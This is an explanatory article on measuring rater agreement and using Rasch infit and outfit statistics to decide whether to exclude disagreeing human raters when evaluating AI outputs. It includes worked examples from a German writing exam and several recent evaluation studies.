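# Infit Statistics and the Exclusion of Disagreeing Raters in Human Evaluation of AI Outputs

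## Two meanings of rater consistency

Developers test AI models partly by human evaluation, in which people called raters score the models' written answers, or outputs, either one at a time or by comparing two. One person's opinion is weak evidence that a model is good or better than another, so evaluators usually collect several scores for each output. These scores differ. Sometimes one rater's scores are quite unlike the rest, and someone has to decide whether to count them.

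Infit, a statistic from educational testing, flags raters whose scores differ from what a statistical model fitted to the whole rater pool predicts. Calling such a rater inconsistent is ambiguous, because a rater can be inconsistent with other raters or with his or her own earlier scores, and either can happen without the other.

In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Cohere paid 46 contractors to grade search results, as a check on a new way of comparing search-ranking programs. Three contractors reviewed each comparison between two programs, and the program whose results most of them graded higher won, so two contractors who agreed could outvote the third. An evaluator might go further and exclude a contractor, either for failing an attention check or for disagreeing too often with the others. A failed attention check suggests that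 the person was not reading, while low agreement shows only that they scored differently from other people.

### How raters differ

In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), the language-testing specialist Thomas Eckes describes the usual ways in which raters differ. The most common difference is in severity, with severe raters giving lower scores than others across the board and lenient raters giving higher ones. Some raters show centrality, the habit of keeping to the middle of the scale. Others show a halo effect, in which an overall impression or one striking feature influences their scores for separate qualities. Raters may also look for different things. Eckes found that even trained, experienced essay raters fell into types, some attending mainly to vocabulary and syntax and others giving more weight to correctness or fluency.

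Evaluators also look for carelessness by including items with an obvious answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), for example, eight raters judged how similar two AI answers were, and the researchers included some pairs of identical answers.

Any of these can lower a rater's agreement with the pool, but they call for different responses. A constant adjustment might correct a severe rater's scores. Scores from random clicking can't be corrected, and those from a rater with different criteria may not need correction.

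### Agreement between raters

Inter-rater agreement can mean that two raters give the same output the same score, or that they rank the outputs in the same order, even if their scores differ. Eckes calls the first "consensus" and the second "consistency". The second label is awkward because it can suggest one rater scoring the same output the same way twice, whereas both forms compare different raters.

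The simplest measure of the first form is the share of outputs to which two raters give identical scores. It flatters them when the scale is short or when nearly everything gets the same score, since they would then match often by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for the luck. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of outputs on which the two raters matched, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would match if each assigned scores at random in their own usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A negative value means the raters matched less often than expected by chance.

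Eckes's data from the writing section of an exam in German as a foreign language provide a worked example. Eighteen trained raters placed essays by 307 examinees at one of four levels, with two raters reading each essay independently. Raters 13 and 16 shared 20 essays and gave 12 of them the same level, so $P_o$ is .60. Rater 13 put 40% of the essays at the bottom level and rater 16 put 45% there, so if they had assigned levels at random at those rates, both would have chosen the bottom level 18% of the time. Adding the corresponding products for the other three levels brings $P_e$ to .26. Kappa is then .34 divided by .74, or about .46. Eckes reports .67 because he uses weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, and all eight of this pair's disagreements were by a single level.

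The correction for chance can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 AI models acting as raters, and for every model, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than chance-corrected agreement.

Kappa in this form handles only two raters. For a larger pool, evaluators often use Krippendorff's alpha. The analyst divides the observed disagreement among the raters' scores by the disagreement expected by chance, then subtracts the result from 1. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. James attributes alpha's popularity to its flexibility, since it works with any number of raters, allows for raters who skipped some items, and on an ordered scale can treat a gap of three points as worse than a gap of one.

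Evaluators use correlations to measure the second form, shared ordering. Two raters' scores can correlate well even when they hardly ever match, as they did for three pairs of raters in Eckes's exam.

| Raters | Essays in common | Same level | Weighted kappa | Correlation (Pearson's r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 16 | 20 | 60% | .67 | .84 |
| 13 and 03 | 21 | 24% | .22 | .66 |
| 01 and 14 | 20 | 10% | .00 | .21 |

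Raters 13 and 03 largely agreed on which essays were better and worse, but rater 03 was more lenient. Their exact agreement was low, with the same level given to only 5 of their 21 essays. In all 16 disagreements, rater 03 gave the higher level, ten times by one level and six times by two.

Raters 01 and 14 are a harder case. They agreed on only 2 of 20 essays, which is no better than chance, and their correlation is also low. Eckes notes that quite a number of researchers would call such ratings useless and replace the raters. He resists this because the disagreements follow a pattern, with rater 01 giving the higher level on 17 of the 20 essays. A difference in leniency therefore explains part of the gap, and Eckes does not claim that it explains all of it. The low correlation suggests that the two raters also ordered the essays differently, but this is weak evidence because rater 01 used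 only the top two levels and the two shared only 20 essays.

Which form matters depends on what the scores are for. An evaluator checking whether a chatbot's answers meet a safety threshold needs raters who mean the same thing by a 3. Raters like 13 and 03 are good enough for finding out which of two chatbots is better, provided that both raters score both chatbots. If the severe rater scores only the first chatbot and the lenient rater only the second, the second may score higher just because its rater was more lenient.

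### Agreement and accuracy

By the usual measures, raters 13 and 16 are one of the best of the 14 pairs that Eckes lists, with the highest correlation and the second-highest exact agreement. But when he estimated the severity of all 18 raters in the exam, these two were the most severe. They agreed because both marked harshly, and on his analysis both strongly underestimated the examinees they read. Eckes calls it the agreement–accuracy paradox when raters agree closely on both the levels they award and the order of the examinees but are still wrong.

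Eckes had no independent record of how well these examinees wrote German, so he judged the accuracy of raters 13 and 16 by comparing them with the other raters. If the pool as a whole had been too generous, these two severe raters might have been the accurate ones. He acknowledges this in a footnote and suggests adding benchmark ratings if there is reason to think the whole group is harsh or lenient. Without a benchmark, a rater's distance from the pool shows that someone is inaccurate, but not whether it is that rater or the others.

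Agreement can also be easy to produce. James points out that oversimplified or biased guidelines may lead raters to agree, and Eckes warns that raters may reach agreement by relying on superficial features of an essay. For example, evaluators who give every long answer the top score will agree with one another on those answers.

### Rating machines and independent experts

How much raters should agree is partly a choice. John Michael Linacre, who wrote the Rasch analysis program Facets, asks its users in Winsteps' *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability* whether raters should act as "rating machines" or as "independent experts".

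Raters treated as rating machines are interchangeable, like optical scanners reading the same answer sheet. The evaluation's organizers train them to give identical scores and expect them to match at least 90% of the time. On this view, a rater who departs from the rest is a faulty instrument, so replacing that rater makes sense.

Independent experts are expected to vary in their ratings. In his 1998 article *Rating, Judges and Fairness*, Linacre asks judges to rate independently of one another "but from the same point of view". They should understand the task and use the scale in the same way, and each should then reach his or her own score. Some disagreement will follow, partly because raters differ in leniency and partly because many small accidents affect any judgement. It therefore makes sense to compare how often the raters matched with how often a Rasch model predicts they would. In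 Linacre's view, agreement a little above the prediction is normal for trained raters, and agreement far above it suggests that they are not working independently. In one sample report on his page, raters matched 29.5% of the time against a predicted 21.6%, which is acceptable for independent experts but would be far too low for raters expected to act as rating machines.

Linacre's page also includes an example in which three senior scientists, whom he calls Avogadro, Brahe and Cavendish, rated seven junior scientists on five traits. Avogadro and Cavendish agreed with each other far more often than the model predicts. Linacre infers that those two share something that sets them apart from Brahe, but not that Brahe was wrong.

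Testers use both approaches. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* says that medical raters behave like independent experts, whereas the people who run essay tests intend their graders to behave like scoring machines. Evaluations of AI outputs include both kinds of task. Raters should act like scoring machines when they check whether a summary gives the right date, but not when they judge whether a story is moving. Problems arise when an evaluator expects machine-like agreement on judgments of the second kind.

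There is also a practical objection to demanding uniformity. Linacre describes a common arrangement in which two judges score each performance and a third steps in if they differ by more than one point. Judges who differ too often may lose their place as "unreliable", so they learn to avoid the ends of the scale, where a large disagreement is possible. Agreement then rises, but the scores carry less information. Linacre argues this from incentives and gives no count of how often judges do it. A crowd worker who knows that low agreement is grounds for exclusion has the same incentive.

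### Consistency within one rater

None of these agreement figures measures intra-rater consistency, the extent to which a single rater gives the same output the same score on separate occasions. The direct way to measure it is to show the rater the output again, after long enough that they are not just remembering their first score. Few researchers do this. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported intra-rater consistency.

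High intra-rater consistency does not prove quality either. Linacre observes that a rater who puts every output in the same category is perfectly consistent. *Reliability without Validity* similarly found that AI models that gave the same verdict on a second run, when acting as raters, often had a severe position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appeared in the prompt.

Abercrombie and colleagues propose reading the two measures together, which gives four combinations. Their experiment, with only 16 raters, did not confirm that the scheme can separate matters of opinion from ambiguous items, so the interpretations below are only reasonable first guesses.

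If raters agree with one another and with themselves, the task is probably straightforward. For example, in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters gave identical pairs the top score for similarity in all 16 judgements on the first day and in 15 of 16 on the second.

Raters may also disagree with one another while each stays consistent, and this case matters most for exclusion. When the same eight people judged how similar two answers were in meaning, alpha was only .329. Yet when they saw a pair again, they repeated their exact score in 19 of 24 cases and never changed it by more than one point. The repeats came within a single session, so memory may have helped. If the repeat scores are taken at face value, these raters held stable but different views, and dropping the one furthest from the rest would have removed an opinion without reducing carelessness.

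If raters agree neither with one another nor with themselves, the task may be ambiguous or very hard, or the work may be poor. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports a case of low self-agreement. An expert labelled the passages of three Sumerian myths, then relabelled them after gaps of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between the expert's sets of labels was only .17 to .29, although the expert had devised the labelling scheme. The study had no second rater, but one could hardly have agreed closely with labels that changed so much.

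The remaining combination, raters who agree with one another but not with their own earlier scores, should be rare. Abercrombie and colleagues attribute it to chance or mass spamming, with one exception. An event such as the #MeToo movement might change how a whole population reads a remark. Raters who scored the remark before and after the event would then agree with one another both times but contradict their own earlier scores.

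## How the Rasch model and infit work

A many-facet Rasch model compares each score with a predicted score, whereas an agreement statistic compares one rater's scores with another's. The analyst estimates each output's quality and each rater's severity from the whole pool's scores, and the model uses these estimates to predict the score each rater would give each output. Infit summarises how far a rater's actual scores fall from the predicted ones.

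### The model term by term

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the basic model in 1960. In its simplest form, it applies to test questions that people get either right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. This gap is measured in logits and equals the natural logarithm of the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure). A gap of zero logits means an even chance. According to the conversion table in Linacre's 2012 tutorial for Facets, a person succeeds 73% of the time when their ability is 1 logit above the question's difficulty, 95% when it is 3 logits above, and 27% when it is 1 logit below.

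A rating scale has more than two categories, so the model for ratings takes the scale one step at a time: the odds of a 3 rather than a 2, then of a 4 rather than a 3. In 1989 Linacre extended the model to cover further influences on a rating, or "facets", such as the rater. Eckes writes it this way:

$$\ln\left(\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}}\right)=\theta_n-\beta_i-\alpha_j-\tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater $j$ gives output $n$ a rating of $k$ rather than $k-1$ on criterion $i$. The right side has four terms:

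- $\theta_n$ is the quality of the output. Eckes calls it the examinee's proficiency.
- $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of the criterion. In Eckes's exam it was easier to get a high score for global impression than for use of language, so global impression has the lower difficulty.
- $\alpha_j$ is the severity of the rater.
- $\tau_k$ is the threshold between category $k-1$ and category $k$. If raters hardly ever award the top category, its threshold is high.

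The analyst sets the average rater's severity at zero, so a positive value means harsher than the average of this pool.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model to human ratings of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers had scored the summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The model therefore has a quality for each summary, a severity for each rater, a difficulty for each criterion and four thresholds between the five score categories.

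Fitting the model means finding the values that make the observed ratings most probable. According to Winsteps, each rater's expected ratings then add up to the same total as the ratings the rater actually gave, and the same holds for each output. A rater's severity therefore accounts for any overall tendency to score high or low, and only the pattern around that tendency can count as misfit.

The model only adds and subtracts its terms, so it assumes that a rater who is one logit harsher than average is one logit harsher on every output and every criterion. Someone who is strict about fluency and generous about relevance doesn't fit that assumption. An analyst can add a term for each combination of rater and criterion. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) did this in *Rating the Raters* for nine AI models that had rated social media comments on a ten-question hate speech survey, and 30 of the 90 extra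 terms differed significantly from zero. In a model without these terms, such departures count as misfit.

### From probabilities to an expected rating

The equation gives the odds for each step of the scale, and together these odds determine the probability of every category. Suppose raters score answers for clarity as 1, 2 or 3. The threshold between 1 and 2 is −1 logit, and the threshold between 2 and 3 is +1. An answer has a quality of 1.5 logits, the clarity criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, and the rater has average severity, which is 0.

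The log-odds of a 2 rather than a 1 are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0 − (−1) = 2, or odds of about 7.4 to 1. The log-odds of a 3 rather than a 2 are 1.5 − 0.5 − 0 − 1 = 0, or even odds. The probabilities of a 1, a 2 and a 3 are therefore in the ratio 1 : 7.4 : 7.4. Dividing each number by their sum, 15.8, gives 6%, 47% and 47%.

The expected rating $E$ is the average of the categories, weighted by their probabilities $P_k$. The variance $W$ is the average squared distance from $E$, weighted in the same way:

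$$E=\sum_k k\,P_k \qquad\qquad W=\sum_k (k-E)^2\,P_k$$

For this answer $E$ is about 2.4 and $W$ is 0.37. If the rater were one logit more severe, both log-odds would fall by one.

| Rater | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 2 | Chance of a 3 | Expected rating | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average severity | 6% | 47% | 47% | 2.4 | 0.37 |
| One logit more severe | 21% | 58% | 21% | 2.0 | 0.42 |

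One logit of severity lowers this answer's expected score by 0.4 points. It would lower an excellent answer's score less, because almost any rater would still give that answer a 3.

The model predicts a variance, $W$, as well as an expected rating. If the expected rating is 2.4, even a rater who behaves exactly as the model describes will miss it every time, because nobody can give a rating of 2.4. $W$ is the average squared difference between such a rater's ratings and the expected rating. It is large when the answer could plausibly get several different ratings, and close to zero when the answer is so good or so bad that nearly everyone would put it in the same category.

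### Why raters must share outputs

Quality and severity enter the equation only as a difference, $\theta_n-\alpha_j$. Suppose one group of raters scores only chatbot X's answers and another group scores only chatbot Y's. If the analyst adds one logit to the quality of every Y answer and one logit to the severity of every rater who scored Y, every predicted rating stays the same. So the analyst can't tell from the ratings alone whether Y's answers are better and its raters harsher, or neither.

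The analyst can separate the two only if both groups rated some of the same outputs. Raters do not all have to score every output, because the model uses only the ratings that exist. If one rater shares outputs with a second, who shares other outputs with a third, the analyst can compare all three, even if the first and third have no outputs in common.

Eckes's exam shows how easily raters can end up in separate groups that share no essays. Seventeen raters read the essays in 14 different pairs, which formed three such groups: one of eight raters, one of seven, and one of only raters 02 and 04. An eighteenth rater, number 06, connected the groups by reading two essays from each of the other raters' workloads. Without rater 06, Eckes could have called raters 13 and 16 the most severe in their group of seven but not in the whole exam.

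However, the connection is weak. Rater 06 read only four of the 24 essays that raters 02 and 04 had scored, so the comparison of those two with everybody else depends on one person's scores for four essays. Facets reports whether a data set is connected, but a connected data set can still be weakly connected.

### Residuals, outfit and infit

Once the model has produced an expected rating, the analyst subtracts it from the actual rating $X$. The difference, $X-E$, is the residual. A residual of one point is unremarkable where ratings naturally scatter and startling where they don't, so the next step is to divide by the square root of the variance. This gives the standardised residual:

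$$z=\frac{X-E}{\sqrt{W}}$$

Linacre's tutorial illustrates this with the Knox Cube Test, in which children try to repeat a sequence of taps on a row of cubes. One child had a 27% chance of repeating a particular sequence and succeeded. Scoring success as 1 gives an expected score of 0.27, a residual of 0.73 and a standardised residual of about 1.7. Another child succeeded on a sequence with only a 3% chance of success. That residual is 0.97, not much larger than the first, but the standardised residual is about 5.6. Analysts commonly treat standardised residuals above 2 or below −2 as significantly unexpected.

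To judge a rater, the analyst needs to combine the residuals from all of that rater's $N$ ratings. Simply adding them would let high ratings cancel low ones, so the analyst squares them first. Outfit is the plain average of the squared standardised residuals:

$$\text{outfit}=\frac{1}{N}\sum z^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum\frac{(X-E)^2}{W}$$

If the rater's scores scatter as much as the model predicts, $(X-E)^2$ equals $W$ on average. Each term then averages 1, and so does outfit.

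Infit uses the same ingredients, but adds up the squared residuals and the variances separately before dividing:

$$\text{infit}=\frac{\sum (X-E)^2}{\sum W}$$

Its expected value is also 1. The formula looks different from outfit's, but infit is also an average of the squared standardised residuals, with each one weighted by its variance. Multiplying $z^2$ by $W$ cancels the $W$ underneath:

$$\frac{\sum W z^2}{\sum W}=\frac{\sum W\,\frac{(X-E)^2}{W}}{\sum W}=\frac{\sum (X-E)^2}{\sum W}$$

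"Infit" is short for "information-weighted fit". A rating gives the most information about an output's quality when the result was in doubt, which is when $W$ is large. Wright and Masters (1990), in *Computation of OUTFIT and INFIT Statistics*, explain that the weighting reduces the influence of low-variance responses, whose results were nearly certain in advance.

Infit and outfit can differ widely. *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics* (Linacre and Wright, 1994) calculates both for imaginary test-takers who answer 16 questions, from easiest to hardest. One gets the first seven right and the next eight wrong, then guesses the hardest question correctly. The guess raises outfit to 3.8, while infit stays at 1.0. Another misses the eight easy questions and gets the eight hard ones right, which would suggest an error in recording the answers. In that case both statistics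 are far too high, at 12.6 for outfit and 4.3 for infit.

Eckes describes infit as an estimate of how consistently a rater uses the scale. Here, consistency means consistency with the model's predictions, which other raters' scores help to determine. This differs from intra-rater consistency, since the analyst can compute infit without anyone scoring anything twice.

### Four raters compared

In this invented example, raters A, B and C are equally severe and score answers from 0 to 6. Each has scored many answers, and the table shows five of them.

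| Answer | Expected rating | Variance | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Sum of variances | | 3.7 | | | |
| Sum of squared residuals | | | 0.5 | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| Infit | | | 0.14 | 0.95 | 3.11 |
| Outfit | | | 0.13 | 1.01 | 3.18 |

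Rater B's residuals are 1, −0.5, 1, −0.5 and 1. Their squares add up to 3.5, and dividing by 3.7, the sum of the variances, gives an infit of 0.95. Outfit divides each square by its own variance, which gives 1.67, 0.31, 1.11, 0.31 and 1.67, and then averages these to get 1.01. B's ratings differ from the expected rating every time, but by about as much as the model predicts.

Rater C's ratings vary about three times as much as the model predicts. C rates answer 1 higher than answer 5, though the model estimates that answer 1 is the weakest of the five and answer 5 the strongest. This is called misfit, or underfit. The cause can't be determined from the infit value alone. C might be clicking at random, or might care about something that the other raters ignore.

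Each of Rater A's ratings is as close to the expected one as whole numbers allow, so an infit of 0.14 is the lowest possible on these five answers. In a Rasch analysis, this seemingly ideal pattern is overfit, because the ratings scatter less than independent judgements should. Eckes lists several possible causes, including centrality, a halo effect, and imitating a partner to avoid a penalty for disagreement. Linacre, in *Diagnosing Misfit*, likewise connects low values with overuse of the middle categories and high values with overuse of the extremes. Analysts usually worry less about overfit than about underfit. Linacre and Wright think low values make a measurement less precise without changing its meaning.

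Infit and outfit are close together for all three raters because the five variances are similar. Suppose B also scores a sixth answer, so bad that nearly everyone gives it a 0. The expected rating and its variance are both 0.1. B gives it a 1. The squared residual is only 0.81, but dividing it by 0.1 gives 8.1, and B's outfit rises from 1.01 to 2.19. Infit rises only from 0.95 to 1.13. One slightly generous score on an easy case can therefore raise a rater's outfit sharply, which is one reason analysts usually give infit more weight.

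Rater D always scores one point below B, giving 2, 1, 3, 2 and 4. Their exact agreement is therefore zero, although they put the five answers in the same order. If D does this throughout, the model estimates D as more severe, and D's expected ratings fall to about 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. D's residuals are then the same as B's, and with the same variances, D's infit would also be 0.95.

In practice, D's infit would be close to 0.95 but not exactly equal to it, because variances tend to shrink towards the end of a scale. If D's variances added up to 3.1 instead of 3.7, infit would be 1.13. D also can't score a point below B when B gives a 0. But the one-point gap does not make D a misfit. An evaluator who excludes raters for low exact agreement might lose D, while one who uses infit would keep D and could adjust for the severity. Infit doesn't show that D is severe, however, so an evaluator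 has to check the severity estimate separately.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Statisticians usually respond to a poor fit between model and data by trying another model, but Rasch analysts treat the model as the definition of what a measurement should be like. According to Winsteps, data points that don't fit the model distort the picture of the quality being measured. Sachdeva and Boudol take a milder view, treating a poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept itself rather than a reason to adjust the model. This approach makes it natural to ask which raters to remove, but it doesn't determine how much misfit is too much.

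The most widely used range for acceptable infit values is 0.5 to 1.5. Linacre (2002), in *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?*, calls values in this range productive for measurement. He considers values from 1.5 to 2.0 unproductive but harmless, and values above 2.0 distorting. Values below 0.5 are less productive and may make the results look more reliable than they are.

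The figure of 2.0 has some logic. An infit of 1.2 means 20% more variation than the model predicts, so at 2.0 the unexplained variation is as large as the predicted variation. Linacre's tutorial compares this to background noise that starts to drown out the music. There is no similar argument for 1.5. Linacre (2003), in *Rasch Power Analysis*, says that the ranges come from informal simulation studies and his experience with hundreds of data sets. *Detecting item misfit in Rasch models*, a critical guide to these rules of thumb, finds no evidence that the sources people usually cite for them are based on simulation studies.

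Narrower ranges have a similar origin. Wright and Linacre (1994), in *Reasonable mean-square fit values*, suggested different ranges for different kinds of test and warned that there are no hard-and-fast rules.

| Type of test | Suggested range for infit and outfit |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, high stakes | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Multiple choice, ordinary | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rating scale in a survey | 0.6 to 1.4 |
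| Clinical observation | 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Judged performance, agreement encouraged | 0.4 to 1.2 |

The last row comes closest to the scoring of AI outputs by trained raters. Its range extends further below 1 than above, presumably because raters who try to agree produce more predictable scores. But Wright and Linacre drew up the table for test items, not raters. According to a commentary on the same page, analysts should usually be stricter with items than with people, because a test reuses its items with many people, while a few "maverick" persons have little effect on anything else. This reasoning does not carry over easily from test-takers to raters, because a maverick rater may score hundreds of outputs.

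Both kinds of range are still in use. Cong and colleagues checked their main finding, that people and AI models have trouble with different summaries, by recalculating their results without raters whose infit or outfit fell outside 0.5 to 1.5. The finding held. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) used the narrower limits for survey questions. The researchers reviewed a question's content if its infit was 1.30 or more, but did not treat a value below 0.70 as a reason to delete it. Neither study automatically removed raters or questions from its main analysis for falling outside the range.

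Whichever range is used, infit can show that one rater is noisier than the rest of the pool, but not that the whole pool is noisy. The analyst fits the model to the same ratings that are being tested, so the average infit in a pool is usually near 1 whatever the quality of the ratings. If everyone in a pool clicked at random, the model would estimate hardly any differences in quality between outputs and would predict wide scatter. The ratings would scatter about as widely as predicted, so most raters would have an infit of about 1.

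For the same reason, a few very noisy raters can push the other raters' infit values below 1. Linacre advises analysts to deal with the high values first, then rerun the analysis before examining the low ones. The order matters for exclusion because removing one rater changes the expected ratings, and therefore the infit, of all the others.

### The standardised version

A rater with only ten ratings may get a high infit by chance. Programs such as Facets therefore also report a standardised value, often labelled Zstd, which shows how surprising the infit or outfit would be if the rater's scores followed the model. The expected value is 0, and values above 2 are conventionally considered significant.

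The conversion uses a cube root, because infit can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, and the cube root makes its lopsided distribution more symmetrical. If $M$ is the infit and $q$ is the standard deviation that chance alone would give it, the standardised value is:

$$t=\left(\sqrt[3]{M}-1\right)\frac{3}{q}+\frac{q}{3}$$

The standard deviation $q$ is about $\sqrt{2/d}$, where $d$ is the number of degrees of freedom, roughly the amount of independent information in the ratings. Because $d$ grows with the number of ratings, the same infit can become significant when there are more ratings, even if the rater's scores are no noisier. For a rater with an infit of 1.3, 50 degrees of freedom give a $q$ of 0.2 and a $t$ of 1.4, which is not significant, while 200 degrees of freedom give a $q$ of 0.1 and a $t$ of 2.8, which is.

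Linacre explains that the standardised value tests whether the data fit the model perfectly, while the unstandardised value, called a mean-square, indicates whether they fit well enough to be useful. No real data fit perfectly, so with enough ratings nearly every rater will fail the standardised test. Linacre estimates that an infit of 1.2 becomes significant in samples of more than about 200, whereas a value of 2.0 or more can go undetected in samples smaller than 10.

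This matters when raters' workloads are unequal, as they often are in crowdsourced evaluations. Excluding everyone with a standardised value above 2 tends to remove the raters who did the most work, even if their ratings depart only slightly from the model. Relying on infit alone may remove raters who gave only a few ratings and had a high infit by chance. Linacre's tutorial suggests looking for raters whose infit is above 1.5 and whose standardised value is above 2. The standardised value adds little in large samples. The study of survey questions had more than 1,000 respondents in each sample, and the researchers ignored standardised values.

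### Infit in Eckes's exam

Eckes reports the severity and fit of all 18 raters in the German exam. The table below shows nine of them, from the most severe to the most lenient. Raters gave each essay they read three ratings, one per criterion.

| Rater | Severity (logits) | Infit | Outfit | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.40 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 60 |
| 13 | 2.09 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 123 |
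| 14 | 1.83 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 129 |
| 15 | 1.21 | 1.39 | 1.43 | 84 |
| 11 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 57 |
| 18 | −0.17 | 1.30 | 1.39 | 63 |
| 03 | −2.01 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 123 |
| 01 | −2.23 | 0.96 | 1.23 | 60 |
| 07 | −2.24 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 204 |

Raters 01 and 14 have the lowest agreement of any pair, but both fit the model well, with infits of 0.96 and 1.10. They differ in severity by 4.06 logits. For an average examinee, the model's expected rating is about 4.2 from rater 01 and 3.2 from rater 14, on a scale where the four levels are scored 2 to 5. The model therefore predicts that rater 01 will usually give the higher level, and the disagreements it predicts add little to either rater's residuals. An evaluator using infit would have kept both raters, even though they would have been the first pair excluded for low agreement.

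Rater 01's outfit is 1.23, noticeably higher than the infit. As with B's sixth answer, this suggests that the rater gave a few surprising ratings to essays whose level should have been clear.

Raters 15 and 18 have the highest infits, at 1.39 and 1.30. Eckes describes their misfit as only somewhat heightened. Both fall within the range of 0.5 to 1.5. With limits of 0.7 and 1.3, rater 15 is outside and rater 18 is exactly at the upper limit. Both exceed Wright and Linacre's upper limit of 1.2 for judged performances, and no other rater in the exam does. Depending on the range, an evaluator would therefore exclude nobody, one rater or two.

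These values are also harder to interpret because each essay had only two readers, apart from the few that rater 06 read. The expected ratings for an essay add up to the total it received, so if one reader's three ratings exceed their expected total, the other's fall short by the same amount. If two readers disagree about an essay by more than their severities explain, the model cannot show which of them rated it unusually.

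Rater 15 shared all 28 of their essays with rater 07, whose infit is an unremarkable 0.94. But rater 07 also read 40 essays with other partners, and good fit on those could offset poor fit on the 28, while rater 15 had no other essays. Similarly, rater 18 shared all 21 of their essays with rater 05, who read another 20 with someone else. The two highest infits in the exam may therefore partly reflect how raters were paired. Eckes also points out that the essays themselves may cause a rater's misfit, since an examinee who writes in an unusual way can receive ratings that the model does not predict.

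## The case for excluding raters who misfit

To find out how well an AI model scores essays, or how good its own answers are, evaluators usually compare it with a reference score built from human ratings. People who favour exclusion argue that the raters behind a reference score must have applied one standard consistently and predictably. Otherwise, a gap between the model and the reference may be due to the raters rather than the model.

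The advice to drop raters doesn't depend on Rasch measurement. In the Council of Europe guide, Eckes cites Tinsley and Weiss, who wrote about reliability between raters in 1975 and 2000, as examples of researchers who would replace raters like 01 and 14 in the German exam. Infit gives supporters of exclusion a more selective rule than low agreement does, because it doesn't penalise a rater for being severe or lenient.

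### The Rasch argument

Rasch analysts have a further reason for removing raters. They want invariance, which means that an output's measured quality does not depend on which raters scored it. Eckes considers this the most important advantage of Rasch models, but it holds only if the ratings fit the model well enough. Sachdeva and Boudol say that to achieve invariance, the analyst must use a model in which the separate influences on a rating simply add up, and must then require the data to fit that model.

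An example shows why the influences have to add up. Suppose an analyst gives each rater a slope as well as a severity, and the slope describes how sharply the rater responds to quality. Raters P and Q pass or fail answers, and each has an even chance of passing an answer of quality 0. P's slope is 2 and Q's is 0.5.

| Quality of the answer | Chance that P passes it | Chance that Q passes it |
|---|---|---|
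| 1 logit | 88% | 62% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 logit | 12% | 38% |

P is more generous than Q to good answers and harsher to weak ones. Which of them is more severe depends on the answer, so no single adjustment makes their scores interchangeable. A statistician outside the Rasch tradition might accept this because the extra number describes the raters better, but a Rasch analyst keeps the simpler model and asks what went wrong with the ratings.

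Raters are not always the cause of misfit, so an analyst may respond to it by rewriting an unclear question or merging categories. Removing raters is the obvious remedy when the ratings have already been collected and most of the misfit comes from a few people.

Supporters of this approach can also point out that a Rasch analysis finds some faults that agreement misses. When Sachdeva and Boudol had nine AI models rate social media comments, the models agreed closely on whether a comment called for violence, with an alpha of .758. But the thresholds for that question were out of order. On a working scale, each step towards the top category requires a more hateful comment than the step before, and here some later steps required a less hateful one.

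### Twelve raters out of eighty

Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, took a strict approach to excluding misfitting raters. They wanted to know whether language models can tell learners of English which aspects of an essay are weak and which are strong, so the models were raters and people had written the essays. They wanted a reference that was "internally consistent, psychometrically calibrated, and representative of expert judgement".

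They started from a public archive of 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English. Eighty trained raters, with varied first languages and occupations, had scored every essay on 11 scales: an overall score from 0 to 100, and ten scores from 0 to 10, with half points allowed, for aspects such as accuracy, logicality and involvement. Only five of the 123,200 possible ratings are missing. Because the raters all scored the same essays, a rater's infit doesn't depend on who they were paired with, unlike in Eckes's exam.

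The 80 raters agreed poorly. Bannò and colleagues fitted a separate Rasch model to each of the 11 scales, with a quality for each essay and a severity for each rater, and calculated every rater's infit on each scale. They kept only the 12 raters whose infit was between 0.5 and 1.5 on every scale. Alpha was much higher among these 12 than in the whole pool, as these six scales show.

| Scale | Alpha, all 80 raters | Alpha, 12 selected raters |
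|---|---|---|
| Overall score | .297 | .579 |
| Accuracy | .278 | .505 |
| Complexity | .252 | .542 |
| Logicality | .237 | .499 |
| Willingness to communicate | .202 | .465 |
| Involvement | .172 | .409 |

Involvement and willingness to communicate had the lowest alphas of all 11 scales before and after the selection, so some of the disagreement seems to come from the qualities the raters had to judge. Even on the overall score, the selected raters were only a little more than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

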